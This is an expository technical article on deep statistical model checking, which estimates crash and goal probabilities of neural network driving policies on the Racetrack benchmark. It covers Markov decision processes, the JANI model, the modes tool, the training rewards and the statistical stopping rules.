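# Deep statistical model checking of neural network policies on the Racetrack benchmark

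## The Racetrack problem, Markov decision processes and model checking

Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) is a method for measuring how a trained neural network behaves when it controls something in an uncertain environment. On the Racetrack benchmark, it estimates the probability that the network will crash from a particular position on a particular track, with a stated margin of error. A team at Saarland University introduced the method in 2020, and its fullest account is the journal version by Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*.

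Most earlier work on verifying neural networks looked at one decision at a time, trying to prove something about the output for a given input or a small region of inputs. This is already hard, but a crash seldom results from a single decision. A car that hits a wall has usually been going too fast for several moves, and chance also matters because the brakes may not grip. Calculating the probability of a crash requires the network, a model of its environment, and a way to follow the two together through many moves. The Saarland team used tools from probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science that computes how likely a system is to do something good or bad, and tested them on Racetrack, a driving game simple enough to play on squared paper.

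### The game and its tracks

Racetrack began as a pencil-and-paper game whose inventor is unknown. People were playing it by the 1960s, and Martin Gardner published the rules in *Scientific American* in January 1973, having learned them from a computer scientist who had picked up the game in Switzerland. Players draw a track on squared paper and take turns moving their cars along it. The cars have inertia, which makes the game feel like racing. Each move repeats the car's last move, changed by at most one square horizontally and one square vertically, so a driver has to start slowing down several moves before a bend.

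The research version keeps the inertia but has no opponents. The track is a grid of cells with walls, a start line and a goal line. The car's state consists of its position (x, y) and velocity (dx, dy), all whole numbers. At each step the driver picks an acceleration of −1, 0 or +1 along each axis, which gives nine choices. The acceleration is added to the velocity, and then the new velocity is added to the position. The car starts at rest and wins by stopping on the goal line or driving through it. It crashes if it leaves the grid or if the straight path of its move touches a wall, even when the landing cell is free.

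One more rule makes the road slippery. With some probability, the noise level, the chosen acceleration has no effect in that step and the car carries on with its old velocity. The main DSMC experiments use a noise level of 20%. (The documentation of the model writes p for the chance that the acceleration succeeds, so the noise level is 1 − p.)

Noise and inertia together make speed dangerous. A car heading straight for a wall at speed 5, with ten free cells ahead and no room to turn, can avoid a crash only if it brakes successfully on every move. It then covers 4, 3, 2 and 1 cells and stands still in the last free cell. At 20% noise, all five brakings work with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so even the best driver crashes about two times in three from that state. The driver's mistake was letting the car get that fast so close to the wall.

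Barto, Bradtke and Singh (1995), in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic-programming*, made the game a test problem for learning algorithms. Their own algorithm runs repeated drives from the start and improves its cost estimates only for the states it visits. In their version, a car that crashes goes back to the start line and continues from there. Bonet and Geffner, in *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP*, used a milder rule, under which a car that hits a wall stays where it was and loses its speed. Under either rule a crash only delays the car, so the natural measure is the expected cost of reaching the goal. In the DSMC version a crash ends the drive, so the probability of crashing is worth measuring, and from some states no driver can be certain of reaching the goal.

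Three tracks recur in this work. Barto-small has a left-hand bend shortly before the goal. Barto-big measures 30 by 33 cells and has several curves. Ring is a loop, so a car can reach the goal along the top or the bottom. Gros and colleagues credit all three to the 1995 paper. That is probably not quite right, since Bonet and Geffner also used three tracks and describe them as the 1995 ones plus one of their own. If their description is correct, only two tracks came from the 1995 paper, and Ring, the one without Barto's name, is likely a later addition.

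### One noisy step

Suppose the car is at (3, 3) with velocity (2, 0), so it is moving two cells to the right per step, and the driver picks the acceleration (1, 1). At a noise level of 20%, two things can happen.

| Outcome | Probability | New velocity | Cells passed | Landing cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration works | 0.8 | (3, 1) | (4, 3), (5, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Acceleration fails | 0.2 | (2, 0) | (4, 3) | (5, 3) |

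The landing cells follow from addition. The cells in between need a rule, because a straight line from (3, 3) to (6, 4) does not pass through their centres. The line is at height 3⅓ when x = 4 and 3⅔ when x = 5. The rule rounds these heights to the nearest whole number, giving 3 and 4, so the car passes through (4, 3) and (5, 4). If either cell is a wall, the car has crashed.

In general, let (dx, dy) be the new velocity and let n be the larger of |dx| and |dy|. The path then consists of the cells

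(round(x + i·dx/n), round(y + i·dy/n)) for i = 0, 1, …, n,

and of the starting cell alone if the car does not move. The technical appendix to the original paper, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues' *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in “Deep Statistical Model Checking”*, spells this out in five separate cases, but they come to the same thing.

Earlier research set n to |dx|, the horizontal speed, regardless of the vertical speed. Gros, Höller and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, trace that rule to Bonet and Geffner's planning work and replace it, as the DSMC model also does. The change makes no difference for the step in the table, since the car moves further in x than in y. It matters when the car moves further in y. For example, a car that leaves (3, 3) with velocity (1, 3) lands on (4, 6). Its horizontal speed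 is 1, so the older rule checks only the landing cell and misses any wall in (3, 4) or (4, 5), while the newer rule checks all three cells. Under the older rule, rotating the map by ninety degrees could therefore change a crash probability.

Rounding still leaves some odd cases. The path of a (1, 1) move includes only the starting and landing cells, so a car can pass diagonally between two wall cells that touch at a corner. Some paths also touch both the goal line and a wall. Gros (2021), in the master's thesis *Tracking the Race*, sensibly counts whichever comes first, so a car that has reached the goal can no longer crash. The DSMC model, however, first tests whether the landing cell is on the grid and traces the path only if it is. Taken literally, this rule counts a car as crashed if it crosses a goal line at the edge of the map and lands outside the grid.

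### What the game leaves out

The Racetrack problem is much simpler than driving on a road. There is one car and no traffic. The driver knows the car's exact position and speed, so sensing is not part of the problem. There are no speed limits or other traffic rules, fuel does not matter, the weather never changes, and space and time are divided into coarse steps.

In *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions*, Baier, Christakis and colleagues acknowledge that Racetrack is far from real automated driving, but defend using it. They divide automated driving into three stages, which are perceiving the surroundings, predicting what others will do, and deciding how to move. Racetrack covers only the third, and it gives the driver a bird's-eye view of the entire track. They plan to start from this simple version and add the missing features one at a time. They had already begun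 with fuel tanks of different sizes, road surfaces of tarmac, sand and ice, and a separate lane-changing problem with other cars.

A crash probability on Racetrack applies to the game, not to real cars. The game's advantage is that its rules are completely known, including the probabilities. For a real road, one would first have to build a model and check whether it was accurate, and any error in the model would carry over into the estimate.

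### Markov decision processes, policies and runs

The standard mathematical model for situations like this, which combine choice and chance, is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, and a transition function. For each state and each action available there, the transition function gives the probability of every possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

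Racetrack can be modelled as a Markov decision process. A state consists of the four numbers (x, y, dx, dy) and whether the car has crashed or reached the goal, and the actions are the nine accelerations. The transition function includes the step worked out above, in which action (1, 1) in state (3, 3, 2, 0) leads to (6, 4, 3, 1) with probability 0.8 and to (5, 3, 2, 0) with probability 0.2. Action (0, 0) is the only one whose outcome is always certain, because an acceleration of zero has the same result whether or not it takes effect. From this state, it leads to (5, 3, 2, 0).

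An MDP alone does not determine the probability of a crash, because this depends on which actions are chosen. A policy, also called a "scheduler" or "adversary" in the verification literature, is a rule that picks an action in each state. In general, a policy may depend on the whole history of the drive or choose randomly between actions. The policies considered here do neither, so they always pick the same action in the same state.

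A policy fixes the action in every state and so reduces the MDP to a Markov chain, in which only chance decides which successor follows each state. If the policy picks (1, 1) in state (3, 3, 2, 0), the other eight accelerations are ruled out and the state has just two successors, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Each state in the induced chain has a definite crash probability, which the MDP alone does not determine. Different policies on the same track induce different chains, so their crash probabilities generally differ.

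A run is one simulated drive through the chain, from a starting state until the car reaches the goal, crashes or hits a step limit, which Gros and colleagues set at 10,000. The limit is needed because a car can stand still or drive in circles for ever. For the same reason, they measure both the goal probability, which is the chance of reaching the goal line without crashing first, and the crash probability, which is the chance of ever crashing. The two need not add up to 1. For example, both are 0 for a policy that never accelerates.

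### Exhaustive and statistical model checking

There are two ways to get such a probability from a model. The first, exhaustive probabilistic model checking, computes it numerically over the whole state space. A state's crash probability is the weighted average of the crash probabilities of its successors. In the example, it is 0.8 times the value at (6, 4, 3, 1) plus 0.2 times the value at (5, 3, 2, 0). Crashed states have the value 1 and goal states the value 0, and the algorithm works out all the other values from these. It can do this for one fixed policy, or it can search over all policies and return the lowest crash probability any of them could achieve. The result has no sampling error, and for a small model there is little reason to use anything else.

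The algorithm needs the whole state space in some form before it can begin, and the number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Barto-big has 990 cells. If each component of the velocity can range from −10 to 10, there are 441 velocities and about 437,000 states, which a modern computer can handle easily. Adding a fuel gauge with 100 levels raises the count to 44 million. Adding a second car instead raises it to 437,000 squared, or some 190 billion, and a table with a single eight-byte number per state would then fill about 1.5 terabytes. Researchers call this growth state space explosion. Bonet and Geffner encountered it on a small scale in Racetrack itself. Value iteration, the usual numerical method, could not solve their third track over the full state space on a workstation with 128 megabytes of memory. It took about three minutes once they had restricted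 the problem to the 172,216 states that a car could actually reach. They warned that this restriction will often fail to help, since in many problems nearly every state is reachable.

Statistical model checking estimates the crash probability by simulation instead of computing it exactly. It generates a number of runs from a given starting state and reports the fraction that end in a crash. For the car braking from speed 5, simulating the five brakings a few thousand times would give an estimate close to 0.67. The estimate is off by more than an error bound ε with probability less than a significance level κ. A simulator stores only the current state and a running count, so its memory use does not grow with the number of states, and the method works even when that number is infinite.

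Statistical model checking also has drawbacks. A tighter error bound takes more runs, and very rare events can take an enormous number because most runs don't contain the event. The estimate holds only for the state in which the runs started. The simulator also needs a policy to choose an action at every step. Some existing tools chose actions uniformly at random or offered a few ready-made policies. On Racetrack, a random driver is so unsafe that Gros and colleagues found an estimated goal probability of 0 in most cases, which is of little use beyond describing random driving. DSMC uses the trained network as the policy.

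### Two ways to learn a policy

The networks in these studies learned to drive in one of two ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the learner drives by trial and error and receives a numerical reward after each step. Gros, Höller and colleagues give 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a crash and 0 for any other step. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and the return of a drive is the discounted sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … of its rewards. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return.

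A network trained to maximize expected return can still be unsafe. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value used in the DSMC experiments, reaching the goal on the 40th step gives a return of about 68, and reaching it on the 20th gives about 83. Suppose one imaginary policy always arrives on the 40th step, for a return of 68. Another arrives on the 20th step in nine drives out of ten and crashes on the 10th step in the other, for an expected return of about 70. The second policy has the higher expected return, although it crashes in a tenth of its drives. The crash probability therefore has to be measured separately from the training score.

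Imitation learning replaces the reward with an expert. For Racetrack, the expert is a search algorithm that finds a shortest route to the goal, and the network learns to reproduce the expert's action in each state. Passive imitation learning trains the network on a fixed set of states that the expert has already labelled. In active imitation learning, the partly trained network drives, the expert labels the states it reaches, and training continues on the enlarged set. Active imitation learning adds these states because a small error in one step changes which states come next, so a network trained only on a fixed set may soon reach positions and speeds that the set hardly covers.

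## A neural network as the policy in a formal model

A trained Racetrack network takes numbers that describe the car's situation and outputs one of nine accelerations. This is nearly what a policy does, and *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the network as the policy. The network settles every choice in the Markov decision process, which leaves a Markov chain that a statistical model checker can simulate. The checker treats the network as a black box and needs only its output for a given state, so the method works with any number of layers and even with policies that aren't neural networks.

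### Action oracles and stalling

In many decision problems, some actions are available only in certain states. Let S be the set of states, A the set of actions, and A(s) the set of actions available in state s. A policy must choose from A(s), but a neural network computes a value for every action in A and selects the action with the largest value, which may not be available in s. Gros and colleagues therefore define an action oracle as any function π from S to A, and call a state s stalled under π if π(s) is not in A(s).

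A simulation cannot continue from a stalled state, since the model contains no probabilities for the chosen action. To record the event, Gros and colleagues extend the MDP before the analysis begins. They add an action †, which is available everywhere, and a state ‡. Taking † leads to ‡ with probability 1. In ‡ the only available action is † again, so a run that enters ‡ never leaves it. The oracle then yields an ordinary policy σ on the extended MDP:

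σ(s) = π(s) if π(s) is in A(s), and σ(s) = † otherwise, including in ‡ itself.

The oracle-induced Markov chain is the chain that σ induces in the extended MDP, and DSMC estimates its probabilities.

The effect appears in a variant of the game where the car's engine limits its speed, as in the later models that Perspicuous Computing's *Racetrack Variants* describes. Suppose the top speed is 3 along each axis, and the model removes any action that would exceed it. The car is at (3, 3) with velocity (2, 0) and the network picks (1, 1), as in the earlier example. With probability 0.8 the car reaches state (6, 4, 3, 1), where the network picks (1, 0). That action would raise the horizontal speed to 4, so the state is stalled and the run ends in ‡. With probability 0.2 the car reaches (5, 3, 2, 0). If the goal probability there is 0.9, the goal probability at the first state is 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 ·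 0.9 = 0.18.

Stalling lowers the probability of reaching the goal but does not count toward the crash probability, because ‡ is not a crash. A network that stalled immediately in every state would have a crash probability of 0. Gros and colleagues mention that an analyst could also estimate the risk of stalling.

Stalling in this strict sense should be rare or impossible on the basic Racetrack model, because the published description gives the car nine possible accelerations in every driving state and mentions no condition on any of them. Klauck (2022), in *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning*, nevertheless reports stalling (runs that end in neither a goal nor a crash) from many starting cells in the first half of Barto-big. Klauck may also be counting cars that stop, or the bounds on the velocity variables may rule out some accelerations at high speed.

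Gros and colleagues decided against using the network's highest-ranked available action to avoid stalling, although this would be easy to do. They wanted to measure the quality of the network, and picking an unavailable action is a fault in the network. With the fallback, the checker would correct that fault, and the estimate would overstate the network's quality. Training a network that never makes this mistake is also difficult. Even for simple linear classifiers, strictly requiring available actions leads to a non-convex optimization problem, in which a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

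Checking a network without a filter makes sense if the network will control the system alone. But if the finished controller will filter out impossible actions, the filter is part of the policy, and the analyst should check the two together. DSMC allows this because any function from states to actions can serve as the oracle.

### Earlier ways of settling the choices

The well-known tools Prism and UPPAAL SMC resolve choices in an MDP uniformly at random by default. On Racetrack, this produces a driver that almost never reaches the goal. The Modest Toolset's statistical model checker, modes, had random choice as one of its settings, which an experiment at RWTH Aachen selected with the command-line option "-R Uniform".

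The other approach was to sample many simple policies, simulate them, and report the best estimate. Hartmanns's *A Statistical Model Checker for Nondeterminism and Rare Events (Artifact)* provides a version of modes that can approximate optimal policies. The usual technique assigns each candidate policy an integer. To choose an action in a state, it combines the integer and the state using a hash function, which makes the choice arbitrary but repeatable. Each policy then takes no more memory than one integer.

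Hashing selects actions without regard to their effects, so good policies are rare among the samples. Suppose a drive to the goal passes through ten states, and a third of the actions would be acceptable in each. Only one sampled policy in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, chooses acceptably in all ten. Noise lowers the odds further, because it takes the car into other states where the policy must also choose well. Researchers are still developing the technique, as *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) shows. Unlike this sampling, which searches for a good policy, DSMC evaluates one that is already trained.

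Gros and colleagues discuss earlier work by Carr and others, who took the policy from a recurrent network, built the full induced Markov chain and checked it with standard methods. This avoids sampling error, but state space explosion becomes a problem again because the checker must store the whole chain, whereas DSMC only simulates it.

### Racetrack as a JANI model

DSMC requires a version of Racetrack that a model checker can read, so the Saarland team wrote the game in JANI, a file format that several verification tools share. A JANI model is a network of automata, which are simple machines that move between locations along edges and update variables as they go.

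The Racetrack model has two automata. The vehicle automaton stores four bounded integers for the position and velocity, and two true-or-false variables that record whether the car has crashed or reached the goal. The collision automaton checks the path of each move. The track is a constant two-dimensional array. Gros and colleagues note that the files for different tracks differ only in this array.

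The vehicle automaton begins each move in a location with nine outgoing edges, one for each acceleration. The chosen edge changes the velocity, or leaves it unchanged if the acceleration fails. The vehicle automaton then passes the start and end of the move to the collision automaton, which checks the cells along the path and returns "valid", "crash" or "goal". After "valid", the vehicle automaton returns to its first location for the next move. After "crash" or "goal", it enters a final location from which no move is possible. The network chooses among the nine edges, which is the only choice in the model.

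The team generated the model files with scripts. According to Perspicuous Computing, the scripts can set the noise level, the collision rule, the starting cell and the starting velocity, and can require the car to park on the goal line. They can also produce a separate file for each starting cell on a list, which is useful because each estimate applies to only one starting state.

### Connecting the network to modes

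Before DSMC, modes had two settings for resolving choices, Uniform and Strict. Gros and colleagues added a third, Oracle, which uses an outside procedure to resolve each choice.

1. The engineers train the network with standard machine learning software and export its weights and biases to a file.
2. When the analysis starts, modes reads the file and rebuilds the network in its own code.
3. Whenever a run reaches a choice, modes passes the current state to the oracle, which evaluates the network and returns an action.
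4. modes draws the random outcome of that action and continues the run to the next choice, or to the end.

The Modest Toolset is written in C#, while the usual tools for neural networks work with languages such as Python. Rebuilding the network avoids this mismatch. Training needs the usual tools because it is computationally heavy and relies on their highly optimized code, but evaluating a trained network only requires passing the inputs through its layers. For a Racetrack network, this takes about 5,600 multiplications and at most a few milliseconds per call.

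Klauck describes a later version with separate settings for networks and for other oracles. The network setting uses TorchSharp, which gives C# programs access to the code behind PyTorch, a common Python tool for training networks. This setting can load networks of any size with any activation functions. In principle, it can also load the convolutional networks used for images, but Klauck did not test those. The other setting connects modes to any program that can receive a state and send back an action.

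In both versions, DSMC measures the rebuilt copy of the network. If an export error changed the copy, for example by putting two inputs in the wrong order, the estimate would be accurate for the copy but not for the original network. Engineers can check for such errors by running both networks on a few thousand states and comparing their actions.

### The networks and their training

The Racetrack networks are small. Each one belongs to a single track and has 15 whole-number inputs.

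| Input | Number of values | Stored in the JANI model's state? |
|---|---|---|
| Position (x, y) | 2 | Yes |
| Velocity (dx, dy) | 2 | Yes |
| Distance to the nearest wall in eight directions | 8 | No |
| Horizontal and vertical distance to the goal | 2 | No |
| Sum of the two goal distances, ignoring signs | 1 | No |

The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and nine outputs, one for each acceleration. Every hidden and output neuron receives the values of all neurons in the previous layer. The first hidden layer therefore has 15 · 64 weights and 64 biases, or 1,024 parameters. The second has 4,160 and the output layer has 585, for a total of 5,769.

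Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds its bias, and applies an activation function. Gros and colleagues write that all neurons use ReLU, the function max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. This probably applies only to the hidden layers, because the nine outputs stand for expected returns, and an action that probably leads to a crash has a negative expected return. If ReLU also applied to the outputs, the network would give the value zero to every action with a negative estimate, making it impossible to rank those actions.

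The team trained these networks with deep Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The q-value of an action in a state is the expected return if the car takes that action and then always takes the action with the highest q-value. Classical Q-learning stores these values in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a network that estimates all nine q-values of a state at once.

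Suppose the car takes action a in state s, receives the reward R and arrives in state s′. Training compares the network's estimate q(s, a) with the target

R + γ · max q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ and γ is the discount factor. It then adjusts the weights slightly to bring the estimate closer to the target. For example, if the reward is 0, the best estimate in the next state is 60 and γ is 0.99, the target is 59.4. An estimate of 55 would move up a little. If the move ends the drive, the target is just the reward. In this way the value of reaching the goal spreads backwards along the track as training continues.

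The reward was 100 for reaching the goal and between −20 and −50 for a crash. Klauck adds that the exact crash penalty depended on the track and the task. Gros and colleagues found that with harsher penalties the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles. To see why, suppose a half-trained policy reaches the goal on the 40th step in half its drives and crashes on the 10th step in the other half. At a discount factor of 0.99, its expected return is about 11 with a crash penalty of 50, but about −12 with a penalty of 100. A car that never moves has a return of 0 in either case, so driving is better than standing still only under the lower penalty.

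Early in training most drives fail, so standing still is even more attractive than in this example. Starting the training drives anywhere on the map helps, because some then begin close to the goal.

When the penalty was too small, the networks instead learned to crash quickly. The expected return does not fully explain this, because even at a penalty of 20, a certain crash is worse than standing still, and the discount makes a late crash better than an early one. A small penalty does make fast, risky driving more worthwhile, and perhaps training often stopped improving before the networks had learned to control that speed.

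These results rule out training a safe driver by raising the crash penalty until it reflects how bad a crash is. The team instead chose rewards with which the networks learned well, and used a discount factor for the same reason, although they acknowledge that discounting does not match the overall Racetrack task. The training return therefore combines success, speed and a somewhat arbitrary crash penalty, whereas the crash probability is calculated without a penalty or discount.

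### Inputs that are not in the model

The definition of an action oracle assumes that the network's input is the MDP state. On Racetrack this is only partly true, because 11 of the 15 inputs are not variables of the model. Gros and colleagues explain in their comparison of learning methods that the position and velocity already determine the state, and that the other inputs are included to make learning easier.

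The 11 extra values cause no mathematical difficulty, because on a fixed track they all follow from the car's position. If f is the function that turns a state into the 15 inputs and g is the network, the policy is π(s) = g(f(s)). This is still a function from states to actions, so the induced process is still a Markov chain.

The journal article describes the network's inputs as the MDP states themselves and leaves networks that need a conversion function to future work. Its example is a network that processes camera images, for which someone would have to generate an image from the model's state. But strictly speaking, the Racetrack networks already need a simple conversion function to supply the wall and goal distances. Neither the article nor the technical note on the JANI model explains where modes gets these distances. The extended version of modes most likely contained code written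 specifically for Racetrack.

The implementation is hard for outsiders to check. The data package *Models and Infrastructure used in "Deep Statistical Model Checking"* (2020) includes the training procedure, the networks and the model generator, but supplies modes only as a compiled program. The Modest Toolset is not open source either, according to the documentation of Momba, a Python library for JANI models.

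The checker must calculate distances exactly as the training program did. If a car is at x = 5 and a wall is at x = 9, the distance is 4 counting up to the wall, or 3 counting only the free cells in between. A network trained with the first definition and checked with the second would receive distances that are one cell too short. It might then brake too early, and DSMC would estimate the crash probability of a more cautious policy than the one the engineers had trained. A large error is unlikely, since the networks drove fairly safely on Barto-small when modes ran them, but a small one would be hard to notice.

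### Training and checking on the same model

A similar problem arises when the rules of the game differ between training and checking. In the original work, the networks learned in a simulator, and modes then checked them on the JANI model. Perspicuous Computing's *Deep Statistical Model Checking* therefore describes a network trained on one task and then used in the model of a "similar task". Sometimes the difference is deliberate, as when the team trained a network at 20% noise and tested it at 50%. An accidental difference is more troublesome because a bad result could come from either the network or the mismatch.

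The conflicting rules for a goal line at the edge of the map may be an example. In Gros's master's thesis, a car wins once it has crossed the line, so a network trained under that rule could well learn to cross at full speed. If the DSMC model counts such a car as crashed, the network's crash probability near the goal would be too high. It is unknown whether any of the published networks were affected.

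MoGym, a toolbox that the Saarland group released in 2022, deals with this by using one JANI file for both jobs. As Klauck describes it, a part called Momba Gym turns the file into a training environment, where a learning algorithm can try actions and receive rewards. Because Momba Gym uses the widely adopted OpenAI Gym interface, existing learning algorithms can work with it directly. After training, another part of MoGym passes the same model and the trained network to modes. The property must have a "reach-avoid" form, meaning that the system should reach a goal state without first entering a bad one, as in Racetrack.

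By default, the toolbox gives the network the model's global variables as input. The user can add the variables of the automaton that the network controls, or include every variable. Training and checking must use the same selection, which removes one source of error as long as the network reads only model variables. To use wall distances, the user would have to add them to the model as variables or calculate them in a Python function supplied as the oracle. The second option is slower because modes must call Python for every choice.

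MoGym's default rewards are 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a dead end and −100 for choosing an unavailable action. It therefore penalizes stalling during training, whereas the original method only detected it afterwards. On Racetrack a crash is a dead end, and −100 is well outside the range that had worked there. A user who kept the defaults might well train a policy that leaves the car standing still, although the rewards are easy to change.

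If the shared JANI file contains a mistake, the network will learn under the mistaken rules and may score well when modes checks it under the same rules. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that DSMC can check black-box policies but requires a formal, executable model of the decision problem. For a board game, this model is a few pages of rules, but many networks learn in simulators that have no formal description. A later tool, PyDSMC, avoids the need for a formal model by running the statistical analysis in the training environment.

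The network controls a single automaton. If another automaton has choices of its own, MoGym makes them uniformly at random and warns the user. The basic Racetrack model has no such choices. In a version with a second car, the crash probability would be estimated assuming the other car moves at random, and the true probability could be much lower if its driver were careful or much higher if its driver were aggressive.

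## Estimating crash and goal probabilities from simulated runs

When a neural network chooses every action, each simulated run on Racetrack reaches the goal, crashes or does neither. DSMC uses these runs to estimate the probability of each outcome. The reliability of the estimates depends on what counts as a crash or a success, how many runs the checker generates, and which statistical rule it uses to decide when to stop.

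### The two properties

Gros and colleagues write both properties as temporal logic formulas, which describe the sequence of states in a run. The crash probability is the probability of ♦ crashed ("eventually crashed"), and the goal probability is the probability of ¬crashed U goal ("not crashed until goal").

No run can satisfy both, because the car stops for good after either event. A run in which the car stands still, circles for ever or stalls satisfies neither, so there are three possible outcomes, and their probabilities add up to 1:

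P(crash) + P(goal) + P(neither) = 1.

Suppose a policy reaches the goal in 70% of drives from some cell, crashes in 10% and idles in the remaining 20%. Its crash probability is fairly low, but it fails to reach the goal in 30% of drives. Gros and colleagues regard the goal probability as the stronger measure because a car can avoid crashing just by idling. Subtracting both estimates from 1 gives the share of drives that neither reach the goal nor crash, but if each estimate can be off by 0.01, this result can be off by 0.02.

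Neither property takes time into account, so a slow drive to the goal counts as much as a fast one. Gros and colleagues mention that an analyst could also estimate the probability of reaching the goal within a given number of steps, and the expected number of steps.

### When a run ends

The statistical model checker modes gives each run the value 1 if it satisfies the property and 0 if it doesn't. *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events* (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2020) describes when modes can assign these values. For the goal property, a run gets 1 when it reaches a goal state and 0 when it crashes. A run also gets 0 if it reaches a state with no way forward without satisfying the property. A run that reaches the goal therefore gets 0 for the crash property, because the car can't move any further.

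modes also detects some endless loops. It remembers the last few states, by default only one, and gives a run 0 if it returns to a remembered state without any random step in between. This should catch a stalled run, since the stalled state leads only to itself. A parked car may escape detection, because one move in the JANI model takes several transitions while the vehicle automaton waits for the collision check. A circling car escapes too if its accelerations can fail, because its steps are then random. Such runs continue until they hit the limit of 10,000 steps.

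The published descriptions of modes do not specify what value such a run gets. The limit mainly helps users find mistakes in models, and they can switch it off. PRISM, which has a default limit of 10,000 steps, reports an error if a run reaches the limit before the property is decided. modes probably counts the run as 0 for both properties, since Klauck obtained results for cells from which many runs reached neither the goal nor a wall. This is not certain, because loop detection could have ended some of those runs.

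If the value is 0, DSMC is, strictly speaking, estimating the probability of crashing within 10,000 steps. The limit hardly matters for a car that heads for the goal, which needs only a few dozen moves, but it could matter for a car that circles. If a circling car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing at each step, it survives 10,000 steps with probability 0.37, so the estimated crash probability would be about 0.63, although the car is certain to crash eventually. Leaving out the undecided runs would be worse, since in the example with 20% parked cars it would raise the estimated goal probability from 70% to 87.5%.

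Running simulations on several processor cores can also bias the result. A drive that ends in an early crash takes less computing time than a full drive, so crash results tend to arrive first. If the checker used results as they came in, it would overestimate the crash probability. modes avoids this by deciding which core's result to count next before that result arrives.

### How many runs the error bound requires

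Let p be the true probability of a crash from a given starting state, and let p̂ be the fraction of n independent runs that end in a crash. Gros and colleagues require

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) < κ, with ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05.

An estimate of 0.23 therefore represents a range of 0.22 to 0.24, and fewer than one analysis in 20 should give a range that does not contain the true value.

The simplest way to meet this requirement is to fix the number of runs in advance. Okamoto proved in 1959 that the probability of overestimating p by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). The same limit applies to underestimates, so the probability of an error in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to κ and solving for n gives

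n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²) = 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up.

The required number of runs does not depend on the size of the track or on the network. Halving the error margin ε to 0.005 quadruples this number to 73,778, while lowering κ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it only to 26,492.

Okamoto's bound holds for every possible p, and most values of p need fewer runs. The standard deviation of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. By the central limit theorem, p̂ is approximately normally distributed when n is large, so it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to ε gives

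n ≈ 1.96² · p(1 − p) / ε².

This comes to 9,604 runs at p = 0.5, about 3,457 at p = 0.1 and 380 at p = 0.01. However, p is unknown, and the approximation is poor when crashes are rare.

### Which rule modes applied

Gros and colleagues' published run counts differ between starting cells, so modes cannot have used the fixed number of runs given by Okamoto's bound. It must have applied a stopping rule during each analysis. According to Budde and colleagues' 2020 article, modes had two such rules at the time for estimating a probability.

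One is an adaptive method by Chen and Xu. It keeps generating runs as long as

n < (2 ln(2/κ) / ε²) · (1/4 − (|p̂ − 1/2| − 2ε/3)²).

When p̂ is 0.5, the second factor is almost exactly 1/4 and the rule requires about as many runs as Okamoto's bound. The factor shrinks as p̂ moves towards 0 or 1, so the rule requires fewer runs. In a test with ε = 0.001 on a model whose true probability was 1, the adaptive method stopped after 4,920 runs, while Okamoto's bound required 1.84 million.

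The alternative, which goes back to Chow and Robbins, recalculates a confidence interval after each run and stops once the interval's half-width is at most ε. It needs roughly as many runs as the normal approximation. The table compares the rules at the DSMC settings, with figures calculated from the formulas rather than measured.

| Estimated probability | Okamoto bound | Adaptive method | Normal approximation |
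|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,445 | 18,440 | 9,604 |
| 0.1 | 18,445 | 7,030 | 3,457 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 1,210 | 380 |
| 0 | 18,445 | 490 | 0 |

The adaptive method is the more likely candidate, because modes used it by default when the user specified ε and the confidence level. The one piece of evidence against it is that Gros and colleagues omit it from their list of the statistical methods in modes, which includes confidence intervals, the Okamoto bound and a test for comparing a probability with a threshold. Their list may be incomplete. The log files in Perspicuous Computing's public data package should show which method was used.

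### Coverage

The choice of rule matters because some rules produce intervals that miss the true value more often than the stated confidence allows. Coverage is the fraction of intervals that would contain the true value if one repeated the whole analysis many times. A rule is sound if its coverage is at least the stated confidence, 1 − κ, for every possible true value.

Confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem often reach 95% coverage only on average over all values of the true probability p. Suppose the true crash probability is 0.01 and an analyst generates 100 runs. With probability 0.37, none of them crashes. The estimate and the estimated standard deviation are then both 0, so the interval is the single point 0 and misses the true value. Coverage is therefore at most 63%, below the nominal 95%.

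Using the same runs to decide when to stop adds a further problem, because the checker is likely to stop when the runs happen to look unusually alike. For example, a checker might generate at least 50 runs and stop as soon as the normal interval is narrow enough. If the true crash probability is 0.05, the first 50 runs contain no crashes in 7.7% of analyses. The checker then stops at once and reports a probability of 0, which is wrong by five times the permitted error. This failure alone exceeds the 5% allowance. The tool modes guarded against it by using an exact interval when the estimate was 0 or 1, but still printed a warning whenever a user chose this type of stopping rule.

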